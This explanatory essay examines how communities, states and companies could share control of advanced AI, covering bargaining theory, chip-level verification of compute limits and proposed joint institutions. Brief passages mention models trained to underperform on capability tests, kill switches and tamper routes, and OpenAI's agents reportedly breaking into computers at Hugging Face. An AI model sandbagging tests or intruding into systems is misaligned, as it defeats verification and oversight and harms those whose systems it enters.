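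### Land and electricity

Local governments have some power over AI companies because data centres need sites. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $18 billion of American data-centre projects that local opponents helped to block between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $46 billion that they helped to delay. Some of the blocked projects will have moved elsewhere. A town may be able to keep out a data centre, but it has little influence over how much AI the world builds.

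Even a clear refusal may not last. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, a small farming community in Michigan, voted four to one against rezoning land for a huge data centre for OpenAI and Oracle. The developer sued, claiming that the township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate use of land. The township settled within weeks and the project went ahead. In return the township got limits on noise and water use, and about $14 million for fire services, farmland and community projects.

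The city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously in August 2025 against annexing the site of a large data centre that would have used city water. The developer switched to a design that needs much less water and pursued the project outside the city limits.

Both communities influenced how the company would build, but neither could stop it from building. They have real control as long as state law lets them say no and they can afford to defend the decision in court. That control is greatest before construction starts, because afterwards they come to depend on the taxes.

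### Community data and models

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand, shows what a community can do with its own data. In 2018, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of spoken Māori for it in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition that it says is 92% accurate. It refused to sell the recordings to outside companies and wrote a licence that lets others use them only in ways that benefit Māori.

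OpenAI trained its speech recognition system Whisper, released in 2022, on data that included more than a thousand hours of audio labelled as Māori and taken from the internet. Te Hiku had no say in this. It does control the recordings it kept private, and it can improve its own tools without anyone's permission. It has much less control over the language as a whole, because its licence does not cover broadcasts and videos that anyone can download, unless courts choose to protect them.

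Open collaborations face a different limit, because they can depend on others for computing power. More than a thousand researchers from many countries worked together on BLOOM, an open-weight model released in 2022 that covers 46 human languages. They chose its training data and wrote its licence. But they trained it on a French public supercomputer, using a grant of computing time worth about €3 million, so the project needed the French government's support. Within a year, companies had published smaller models that performed better.

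A community that has downloaded BLOOM controls its copy as long as it has the hardware to run it and the model remains good enough for its needs. In a direct contest such as cyber defence, the model would soon stop being good enough.

### Public input

Some developers have asked the public what rules their AI should follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The resulting principles overlapped by about half with those Anthropic had written. Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles, which was as capable as one trained on the company's own and showed less social bias in tests.

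The experiment shows that ordinary people can write workable rules for AI. But Anthropic chose the participants, selected and combined their statements, and decided what to do with the result. In 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its public models, but the participants had no power to make it adopt any others.

Public input has more force when a government gives it legal effect. In 2024 Taiwan's government sent text messages to 200,000 people and chose about 450 of them to discuss fraudulent online advertisements, including some that used AI-generated images of celebrities. Parliament passed a law against such fraud a few months later. The citizens still depended on officials to set the question and on legislators to act, but the resulting law binds companies that never agreed to consult the public.

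### Employees

The employees of an AI company can stop its work, a power the public lacks. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned as chief executive within five days. Their victory also weakened the board, whose job was to keep the company to its mission. Many employees owned shares whose value depended on the outcome, so they were not simply defending the public interest.

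Google's employees won a narrower fight in 2018. Several thousand signed a letter against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons. Palantir took over much of the work, and Google withdrew its promise in February 2025.

During the Anthropic dispute, employees of OpenAI and Google supported their competitor in a brief to the appeals court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They signed in their personal capacities, and OpenAI kept its own deal with the Pentagon. A refusal by all the leading developers would be much harder to get around, because the Pentagon could not switch to another supplier.

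Employees have power today because they can resign without permission. That power, like the power to hold a general strike, will shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

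## When can rivals agree to share control, and keep the agreement?

Rivals can agree to share control whenever each would get at least as much as it could expect from a fight. Because fighting harms both sides, such a deal almost always exists. Keeping it is harder, because a side that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. A limit on its strength that the other side could check would save the deal, but methods for checking limits on AI were still crude in 2026. With three or more powers, any two may also find a better deal that leaves out the others.

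### The bargaining range

War puzzles economists and political scientists because it wastes things both sides want. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states do not agree to what the war would have given each of them and avoid the losses.

Say A and B both want something worth 1, such as a market or a stock of chips. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. When p is 0.5, each side expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from a war, so both prefer a split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. In general, both prefer a split to war when A's share is between p − 0.1 and p + 0.1. Below that range A would rather fight, and above it B would.

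The bargaining range is 0.2 wide, the sum of the losses the two sides would suffer by fighting. If A is stronger, the range shifts but does not close, so unequal power alone is no reason for war. If A would win with probability 0.8, it gets between 0.7 and 0.9, and B accepts the smaller share because a war would leave it with less.

The result holds only if the two sides have compatible views about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each expects 0.9 from a war after the cost of fighting, and no split of 1 can satisfy both. Fearon attributes such disagreements to secrets that states have reasons to keep or lie about. Before their war of 1904, Japan could not convince Russia of its strength by explaining its plans, because that would have helped Russia counter them. A government with a powerful cyber weapon has the same problem, because demonstrating the weapon would show its rival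 which flaw to fix.

Some prizes look impossible to divide, and being first to superintelligence may be one. Two rivals could still toss a coin for it. If the prize is worth 1 and each rival expects 0.4 from a war, both would prefer the toss, which gives each an expected 0.5. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that the difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result.

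A large advantage from attacking first can also remove every safe split. If surprise raises an attacker's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65, A and B can each expect 0.55 from striking first, after subtracting the losses from war. No split can give both sides that much, because the shares add up to 1. Fearon doubts that this has caused many wars by itself, since even the leaders of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. But threats to sabotage a rival's AI project work only if carried out in time, so they push states towards a situation where each gains by attacking first.

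### Why a coming shift in power breaks the deal

Now suppose A and B divide something worth 1 in every period, such as a year, forever. Both value a gain next period at 0.9 of the same gain now. All the periods together are then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 today, and nine tenths of that comes from the periods after the first.

A has an even chance of winning a war today. From the next period on, its lead in AI would raise that chance to 0.9. Whoever wins a war keeps everything from then on, so B can work out its choices as follows.

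1. If B fights now, it gets an average of 0.4 a period, as before.
2. If B keeps the peace, the most A can give it in the first period is everything, which is 1.
3. From the second period on, A could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war. It will not settle for less, so B can get at most 0.2.
4. B's average from peace is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

Since 0.4 is more than 0.28, B attacks while it still can. Both sides end up worse off than under a permanent even split, which would have given each of them 0.5. A would gladly promise such a split to avoid being attacked. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would like A to guarantee its future restraint, but both know the guarantee would be worthless once A was dominant.

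This can happen even if A is not greedy or hostile and B is not mistaken about anything. Fearon stresses that a declining state mainly fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than a later attack. In 1914 German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia could have promised not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that once it was stronger. Fearon adds that this worry probably made Germany more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

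The figure of 0.28 favors B because it assumes a stronger A will take only what it could expect from a war. In Fearon's version, A raises its demands until B is barely willing to accept them rather than fight. A war in the second period would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to B, so B would get nothing from then on and its average from peace would be only 0.10.

Several changes would save the peace. The table gives B's average per period under the generous assumption.

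| Change | B's best peace | B's war | What B does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.40 | Fights |
| A's later chance of winning stays at or below 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.40 | Keeps the peace |
| A takes three periods to reach 0.9, not one | 0.42 | 0.40 | Keeps the peace |
| War costs each side 0.2, not 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.30 | Keeps the peace |

More exactly, the limit in the second case is about 0.77. B needs at least a third of the total in later periods, because 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4. A will leave B that third only if A could expect no more than two thirds from a war, which means its chance of winning is no higher than 0.67 + 0.1. If A instead leaves B as little as it can, the limit falls to about 0.57.

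These probabilities are easier to picture as ratios of strength. In a common formula, a state's chance of winning is its strength divided by the two sides' combined strength. A 0.9 chance then means that A is nine times as strong as B, 0.77 means 3.3 times and 0.57 means 1.3 times. A deal can leave one rival stronger, but it has to keep the leader from getting too far ahead.

A also benefits from the limit, because it can then average up to 0.6 a period, compared with 0.4 from the war it would otherwise face. Fearon notes that a rising state can have good reason to give away some of its new strength, and that European powers once did this. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too.

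The third row shows why the speed of AI progress matters. When A rises slowly, it has several periods to compensate B, and B has less reason to hurry. An agreement to slow down therefore works much like a cap. An intelligence explosion that took A from parity to dominance in a few months would leave A almost no time to compensate B.

Powell found that in all these cases, war follows when the shift in power is larger than what peace saves. In the example, A can secure 4 of the total 10 by fighting now, or 8 by fighting next period, which is worth 7.2 today. The shift is 3.2 and peace saves only 2, so there is war.

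The same rule covers bargaining over things that are themselves sources of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Chips and data centres are similar, because a rival can use them to gain more power. Small concessions are less dangerous than they seem, because each moves the balance only slightly and the two sides can adjust. In Powell's model, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a single concession would have to shift the chance of winning by at least a quarter to make fighting certain. Handing over the weights of a superintelligence might cause a shift that large, but selling a rival one more shipment of chips would not.

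### Would vast gains make sharing easy?

Eric Drexler, who proposed AI services as an alternative to a single AGI, is more hopeful, and *Gaming the Future* from the Foresight Institute largely agrees. He argues that if AI multiplies the world's resources many times over, a modest share of them would be worth more to any state than everything it could conquer today. Trying to take everything would add little to that and risk losing it all, so states would have more reason to share than to fight.

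The second half of this argument holds up well in the worked example. B keeps the peace if each side would lose a little over 0.16 from a war, instead of 0.1. A war could easily destroy that much if the gains from AI depend on trade, working chip factories and foreign customers. But if A would take as much from B as it could, each side's loss would have to reach 0.4.

Larger gains alone make peace harder to keep. If the total grows tenfold after the first period, whether or not there is a war, B can still expect 40% of everything by fighting. If it keeps the peace, it gets all of the first period, which is now a tiny part of the whole, and a fifth of the rest. That is about 21% of the total, down from 28%. A has less to offer while it is weak, because most of the wealth arrives when it is strong.

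Drexler's strongest point is that additional wealth usually matters less to those who already have plenty. If B valued its share at the square root of its size, a fifth of the total would be worth about 0.45 to it instead of 0.2. Peace would then be worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.45 ≈ 0.50, more than the 0.4 from war. A government that mainly wants its citizens to be rich might reason this way.

If B is a government that wants security, it probably would not accept a fifth of the world's resources, because its safety depends on its share, not the absolute amount. It might be very rich and still unable to refuse a demand. It would also have to trust A to leave it the fifth. A might do so out of decency, since it would hardly notice the loss, but B has to decide whether to fight before it knows whether A will. Vast gains give A less reason to break its promise but don't make the promise binding, so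 the hopeful argument works only if something else holds A to it.

### Three or more powers

With three powers, a deal can fail even if nobody's strength is changing. Suppose A, B and C are dividing a total of 1, and any two of them can exclude the third. If they split it equally, A and B can each do better by taking half and leaving C with nothing. C can then offer A 0.6 and keep 0.4, which leaves both better off. B, now excluded, can offer C an even split, which excludes A, and the cycle continues.

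Every division has this problem. A pair will want to leave unless it already holds the full 1. If all three pairs did, their holdings would add up to 3. But each power belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' holdings add up to 2. Game theorists use the term "core" for the set of divisions that no group can improve on. In this game the core is empty.

Ray (2010), in *Multiple Threats to Peace*, found a similar problem in societies with many possible lines of conflict. He assumed that the parties know everything and keep every promise, so neither secrets nor broken promises could cause a war. They could divide the prize in a way that prevented any one conflict, but sometimes no division prevented all of them at once. Small groups are especially hard to satisfy when the prize is divisible, because each member stands to gain so much that the group fights hard. By his formulas, a group that makes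 up a tenth of society could expect about 16% of the prize from fighting everyone else, so ten such groups would want 156% between them. If a war destroyed half the prize, each would expect only 8%, and an equal division of 10% each would satisfy them all.

Ray reached the opposite result for public goods, which every member of the winning side enjoys in full. A small group then gains nothing from its size, and under his assumptions a peaceful division always exists. An agreement on protection from an AI catastrophe might therefore last longer than one that divides chips or markets.

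*More dangerous than dyads* (Gallop, 2016) gives a reason to doubt that states would easily agree on safety rules. In its model, three states can always divide an ordinary good peacefully, but there may be no policy that all three accept. To illustrate, suppose three equally strong states must choose a limit on AI training, on a scale from 0 (strictest) to 1 (loosest). They want 0, 0.5 and 1, and each would lose 0.1 by going to war. The strictest state could attack the middle one, with an even chance of getting 0 or 0.5, so it will accept no limit looser than 0.35. By the same reasoning, the loosest state will accept none stricter than 0.65, so no limit is acceptable to both.

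No policy satisfies both, but in this case a third state deters an attack by threatening to join in. A three-way war would on average leave the attacker 0.5 away from what it wants, in addition to the losses from fighting, so all three settle for 0.5. Gallop also found cases in which the third state stays out and others in which all three fight. He reports that militarised disputes between two states became wars about 2% of the time, and those with more participants about 15%. That comparison exaggerates the effect of having more participants if disputes that draw in many states are more dangerous to begin with.

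The simplest remedy is to require all three powers to agree to every decision. No pair can then exclude the third, and any division that gives each power at least what it could secure alone is safe. But any power can block any change, and may demand concessions in return for its consent. A unanimity rule also does not restrain a pair that can get its way by ignoring it.

Another remedy is to make exclusion wasteful. If any two of three powers could secure only 0.6 of the total by themselves, an equal three-way split would give each pair 0.67, so no pair would leave. Three powers can share stably if no pair could secure more than two thirds of the total by acting alone. Drexler's argument is more persuasive here than against the commitment problem, because excluding a power that makes essential chips or buys much of the output would greatly reduce what the others could gain.

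Side payments help when some pairs can secure more than others. Suppose A and B could secure 0.8 together, but either could get only 0.5 with C. A and B would leave an equal three-way split. If C gave up part of its equal share, so that A and B got 0.4 each and C got 0.2, the agreement would hold.

Expecting to deal with each other again is not always enough to make rivals keep an agreement. Suppose three powers split control equally each round, and any two can shut out the third and take half each. If the agreement collapses and pairs form at random, each power is in the winning pair two times in three, so it still averages a third. The threat of collapse therefore deters nobody unless the scramble to form pairs wastes some of the total. If it wastes a fifth, a power that betrays the others gains about 17% of the total in that round but loses about 7% in every later round, so a patient power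 does better by keeping the agreement.

The lesson fails entirely if the pair can shut the third power out permanently. Fearon compares rivals in this position to two gunslingers, either of whom could shoot the other in the back. The prospect of meeting again restrains neither, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate. An AI lead large enough to disarm a rival permanently would also remove the threat of retaliation.

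An outside guarantor could punish whoever broke the deal, but a multipolar world by definition has no power above the poles. Smaller states that supply something the poles need, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, could partly fill this role by cutting off supplies to violators. They would have to be willing to do so and able to survive the response.

### How states could check a limit

A limit on a rival's strength is reassuring only if it can be checked, but letting human inspectors into an AI project exposes its secrets. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) warn in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that this could speed up the race by passing technology between rivals. A neutral inspector would avoid this by reporting only whether each side was keeping the rules, but the great powers would struggle to agree on one.

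Counting compute is less intrusive because it requires knowing how many chips a country has, not what it has discovered. But in 2026 outsiders could not count even chips accurately, and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips had a more than fivefold range. The agreement in the worked example would require much better measurements. If A must stay below 3.3 times B's strength, and B can measure the ratio only to within a factor of two, A has to keep its measured strength below about 1.6 times B's for B to be sure it is complying. With a fivefold error, B could not be sure A was under the limit even if their measured strengths were equal.

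Petrie and colleagues propose building the neutral inspector into the chips. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which monitors everything that goes in and out. The processor would sign its reports with a secret key so that nobody could forge them. Many processors could combine their reports into one statement, for example that training a model took less than an agreed amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure. Opening the case would make the device erase its key and perhaps destroy the AI chip.

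The processors could also enforce rules set by a chip's owner or by a group of states. In the strictest version, the processors would block a large training run until several states had approved it. They could also stop the chip if it didn't receive an update every three months or so, which would let the states revise the rules as AI changed.

The same chips could let a leading state give a rival power as well as promises. The leader could put its model on sealed chips and hand them to the rival. The rival could then use the model privately, and the leader could not take it back, but the rival could not copy the model or remove its safeguards. That would narrow the gap in strength between them, much as exchanges of territory once did between European states.

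### Weak points

Rivals that used chips to enforce an agreement would have to trust hardware that one of them had probably made. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that states design the devices together and justify every design choice to one another, which would make back doors harder to hide. Rivals that could not work together might put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and have the device lock whenever their outputs differed.

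Someone could also cheat by tampering with devices in the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose placing representatives of each bloc on site, assigning devices to buyers at random, and closely examining perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If the examination always detects tampering, a cheater who slips in 1,000 altered devices has a 63% chance of being caught, and one who slips in 5,000 has a 99% chance. Secretly training a frontier model would take at least that many. Stealing a finished model might take only one altered device, which the sample would miss 99.9% of the time. The method is therefore much better at catching large secret training runs than at preventing theft.

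Older chips are a larger gap, because they lack guarantee processors and a state could stockpile them or make more in secret. If the world's compute tripled every year, chips made before the changeover would still be a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chips, factories and large data centres, and relying on intelligence agencies to look for the rest.

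A cap on compute is also only a rough limit on strength. A developer that found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute could stay within the cap and still pull far ahead. Testing the models would be more direct, but a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very hard unsolved problem.

Finally, states could use the power to approve updates to obstruct one another. If every state had to sign each update, any one of them could threaten to shut down all the others' chips. If a majority were enough, two of three powers could rewrite the rules against the third, which is another case of the empty core. Aarne and Petrie discuss a baseline set of rules that would stay in force when the states disagreed. A dispute would then stop new training runs, but hospitals and power companies could keep using the AI they already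 had.

In April 2025 the whole system was still a design. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but expected the first versions to be less secure and to enforce simpler rules. Nvidia's chips could already encrypt their work, but not yet across the many chips needed for a large training run. In late 2026 the American government still relied on licences to restrict China's use of rented chips. For now, a rival deciding whether to trust a limit would have to rely on licences or similar paperwork.

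## Which arrangements for sharing control have been proposed or agreed?

By December 2026, several writers had designed institutions through which states or shareholders could jointly control advanced AI, but nobody had set one up. Governments and companies had made some voluntary pledges, and the United States and China had agreed on an alert channel without settling how it would work. The European Union had a law with penalties, while United Nations bodies could only advise. None of the proposals or agreements reserved a vote for communities.

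### What there is to divide

Rivals can share some parts of control over advanced AI without sharing the others:

- the decision to start, pause or stop a large training run
- the model's weights
- the rules the model follows, including whose instructions it obeys
- the compute
- the revenue
- vetoes over any of these

Revenue is the easiest to divide, but it gives the least control. A country that received a tenth of an AI company's profits but had no vote could not stop the company from training a system that threatened that country. States can also divide a model's weights. Each can take a complete copy, which lets it use the model alone, or each can hold one part of an encrypted copy, so that nobody can run the model until enough of them agree.

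The rules for governing the first AGI project may matter most. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that whoever governs that project decides whose instructions its systems follow, and by default also controls the systems those systems build. After a large enough intelligence explosion, the project's board could be running a de facto world government.

### How votes turn into power

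A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose four members hold 45, 25, 20 and 10 votes, and a decision needs 51. The largest member can win with the support of any one of the others. The other three can outvote it only if they all agree. The member with 10 votes is therefore as useful to a coalition as the member with 25.

The Banzhaf index measures this kind of power. A member is critical to a winning group if the group would lose without that member. A member's power is the number of winning groups to which it is critical, divided by the total of these counts for all members. The table names members by their votes.

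| Group | Critical if 51 votes are needed | Critical if 67 are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 25 | both | both |
| 45, 20 | both | group loses |
| 45, 10 | both | group loses |
| 25, 20, 10 | all three | group loses |
| 45, 25, 20 | 45 | 45 and 25 |
| 45, 25, 10 | 45 | 45 and 25 |
| 45, 20, 10 | 45 | all three |
| All four | nobody | 45 |

When 51 votes are needed, the largest member is critical six times and each of the others twice, so their shares of power are 50%, 17%, 17% and 17%. When 67 are needed, the counts are five, three, one and one, and the shares become 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%. The largest member gains a veto, because the other three have only 55 votes between them. The higher threshold here shifts power from the two smallest members to the second largest, although people often defend high thresholds as a protection for small members.

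A small member's votes can even have no effect. If the members held 40, 30, 25 and 5 votes and a decision needed 51, any two of the larger three could win, and the member with 5 votes could never change a result. The index assumes that every group of members is equally likely to form, which is not true of real alliances, but it is a useful check on any proposal that offers small members a seat.

### The Intelsat precedent

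Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) uses it as evidence that states can jointly build a technology with commercial and strategic value. The US Congress voted for a global satellite system in August 1962, and the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements two years later. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

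Votes depended on how much each country used the system, which Intelsat first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1% of the votes. Its share fell as new members joined, but the agreements guaranteed that it would never drop below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also required 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so the United States needed some European votes. If there was no agreement after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5 points, so Europe could delay a launch or a budget but not block it for ever.

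The allies accepted these terms because they had little choice and the terms were temporary. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology. In return for initial control, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later, when everyone expected its lead to be smaller. That agreement took effect in 1973. It capped the American vote at 40%, moved management away from the American company that had run the system, and created a procedure for members to set up separate satellite networks.

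That bargain worked because the leader expected to grow relatively weaker. A country that expected AI to widen its lead would have less reason to promise a renegotiation, and its allies would have less reason to believe the promise. This commitment problem also makes other deals break down when power is about to shift. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance is growing.

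Another objection is that AGI would have far greater military uses than communications satellites, and members might leak the technology. An online commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that a multilateral project could not stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make it undesirable. To reduce this risk, Forethought proposes giving full access only to a few trusted founders and less to later members. It also notes that the United States relies on its allies much more for AI than it did for satellites, because of companies such as ASML and TSMC. This gives the allies more bargaining power, but could slow the negotiations.

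### An international AGI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a detailed plan based on this history, called "Intelsat for AGI". The nine founding members would be the Five Eyes intelligence allies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential to the semiconductor supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan would not be a founder, although it makes almost all the leading AI chips, because its absence might make China more willing to join. China could buy in later, as could any other country or large company.

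Members would ban frontier training outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought expects this to speed up AI at first, and accepts that in exchange for a lead large enough to allow pauses later.

Votes would be based on ownership. The United States would own 52%, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Countries in good standing would receive 10% free, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote.

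Ordinary decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States would have all the power on the Banzhaf index and the other members none. Major decisions include the rules the AI follows, when to deploy a model and when to release its weights. These need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, so any four of the eight allies could block one.

The founders' consent could be the only real check on the United States. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23% and the project counted only shares that carry votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, enough for a two-thirds majority on its own. Yet Forethought's draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote, so anyone who took up the proposal would need to add the founders' consent back.

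Forethought wants fixed votes because AI could make populations grow very quickly, through digital citizens or artificial wombs, and the fastest-growing country could take over under one person, one vote. It rejects one country, one vote because about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States.

It argues for a coalition of democracies rather than a worldwide one, partly on the grounds that the United States would refuse to give up so much power to the whole world. It also argues that most of the benefit comes from avoiding a single ruler. Moving from one ruler to a government representing 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. People outside the coalition are unlikely to be reassured by this, since they would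 have no vote on who rules them.

Outside countries in good standing would instead get cheap access to some models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a share of the free 10%. To be in good standing, a country must verifiably not have trained models using more than 10²⁷ operations without permission, and must not have attacked members. A country that lost its good standing would lose all AI-related trade. If every country qualified, India would own about 0.9% of the project and Malawi about 0.04%. A seat on the board requires more than 1% of the investment, so even India would have to buy a larger share to get one.

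The strongest objection is that the United States could take control of the data centres once AGI existed. Forethought proposes putting half the compute in other founding countries and giving every founder's leadership access to kill switches. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights, and two thirds of the founders would be needed to decrypt them.

These measures would make a seizure harder, but half of the compute would still be on American soil, where a determined government might remove the switches and train a new model. The founders would have to replace the interim treaty within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But after a fast intelligence explosion, five years could be long enough for one member to gain a decisive advantage before renegotiation began.

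Forethought thinks allies could still persuade the United States to join. They could share the costs and secure the US supply of chips, or threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets or sell to China instead. Forethought is hesitant because the arrangement would be unusual, might make slow and poor decisions, and might concentrate power more than well-regulated private development would. It presents the plan as work in progress.

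### Open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes building on companies and property law rather than a new treaty. One or several companies would develop AGI under the laws of their host country, probably the United States, and people and governments worldwide would buy shares in them. Rival powers could invest too, up to a limit such as 20% of a company for any one country. The host government could stop dangerous products, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose special taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares.

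Bostrom hopes that this would turn rivals into part-owners. A Chinese investor who owned part of the leading American company would profit from its success and have less reason to support sabotage. The model also requires no treaty and little public money, and it resembles the current arrangement, since several of the companies involved are already publicly traded.

A shareholder's votes need not be proportional to their ownership. In Bostrom's illustration, a Class A share carries one vote and a Class C share carries 1,000. If a founder held one Class C share for every 999 Class A shares in other hands, the founder would own 0.1% of the company and have 50.03% of the votes. Shareholders around the world would then share the revenue, but one person would control the company. Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely distributed too, but the model does not guarantee this.

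Critics object that the model gives power to whoever is rich enough to buy it, and the richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom replies by comparing the model with the realistic alternatives. An American government project would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He estimates that its Gini coefficient would be 0.96 even if all Americans had equal stakes in it, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. A coefficient of 0 means perfect equality, and 1 means that one person has everything. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares for people too poor to do so.

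The gap between 0.96 and 0.92 is small. These figures measure ownership of shares, not votes, so the comparison is fair for money but reveals little about control. In an online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one commenter would accept the model only if regulators made companies put most of the investment into safety research and diluted existing owners' stakes so that a few early investors did not control the votes.

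The host government could still break its promises, and its treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows how hard it can press a company it has quarrelled with. Bostrom suggests that companies put some data centres and legal rights abroad, and that wealthy and powerful people in the host country own shares, which would give them a reason to resist a seizure. He also describes a lock that several countries could control jointly. Each country would regularly send the data centres a signed message, and the computers would run only as long as enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, six countries would have to stop sending messages to shut the system down.

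Bostrom concedes that rivals might invest in the American companies and still build their own AGI, because the United States could refuse to sell them its best systems. He claims only that owning shares would give them more reason to hold back, and he regards the model as a temporary step toward some later form of government.

### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

A 2026 proposal combines a joint institution with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the standoff in which each power threatens to sabotage any rival's attempt at a monopoly. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most of the world's frontier compute at a few remote, closely monitored sites and develop AI there. At first it would have a strong executive, which a parliament could dismiss. The executive would be modelled on the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which ran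 the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours from 1952. As tensions eased, states would get back more of the compute under quotas based on population and need.

To enforce the rules, the institution could cut off a member's access to AI step by step. Any group of about 30% of the members could also switch off the compute remotely, even against the institution's wishes. As a last resort, a state with the means could bomb the sites, which is why they would be far from cities.

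The proposal's low threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose there are nine members, each with a 5% chance in any year of wrongly wanting to shut down a harmless project and a 50% chance of being willing to shut down a dangerous one. If they decide independently, the chances are as follows.

| Members needed to switch off | Harmless project stopped in a year | Dangerous project stopped |
|---|---|---|
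| One | 37% | 99.8% |
| Three | 0.8% | 91% |
| Six | almost 0% | 25% |

A threshold of three of nine members, about a third, does well on both counts. The probabilities are invented, though, and allies would not decide independently. Three members that always voted together could stop everything as if they were one. Still, a minority switch avoids the two worst cases, in which one state can extort the rest or a large majority has to agree before anyone can act.

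According to the strategy, even the United States, with about 72% of the world's AI compute, would be better off handing most of it over than racing, because nuclear-armed rivals that feared permanent subjection might strike its data centres first. France, Britain and other European states would make this threat clear early by announcing which AI developments they would treat as a threat to their security and how they would respond, with steps ranging from trade restrictions through sabotage to missile strikes.

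Supporters add that the institution could form quickly, since the European Coal and Steel Community began work a little over two years after the French government proposed it. But the Community's members were not giving up a lead in a technology they thought might decide who ruled the world. The threats would also have the weaknesses of any deterrence by sabotage, since a government can misjudge how close a rival is to a dangerous system. The person who proposed the strategy is still unsure whether pressuring other countries would do more good than harm.

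### The designs compared

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat for AGI | Open global investment | Multi-Sovereign strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Members, with 60.1% for the US at first | Members, with 52% for the US | Shareholders, within the host country's law | An executive that member states appoint |
| Who can block | The US, and to some extent Europe | The US, or any four allies on major decisions | The host government, and perhaps countries holding keys | About 30% of members |
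| What happens to a member that goes its own way | Little, after 1973 | It loses AI-related trade | An investor can sell its shares | Others can switch off its chips or attack them |
| Who has little or no say | Developing countries, at the start | Taiwan and China among the founders | People without savings | Companies |

The more a design is meant to prevent rival projects, the harder it is for members to leave. This protects them from a race, but a country unhappy with the rules cannot start its own project the way dissatisfied Intelsat members launched their own satellites.

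### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI, have agreed on much less than any of these designs require. In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information each side would share.

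In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that for the channel to work, each government would first need to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. One likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought that September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow, because China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up.

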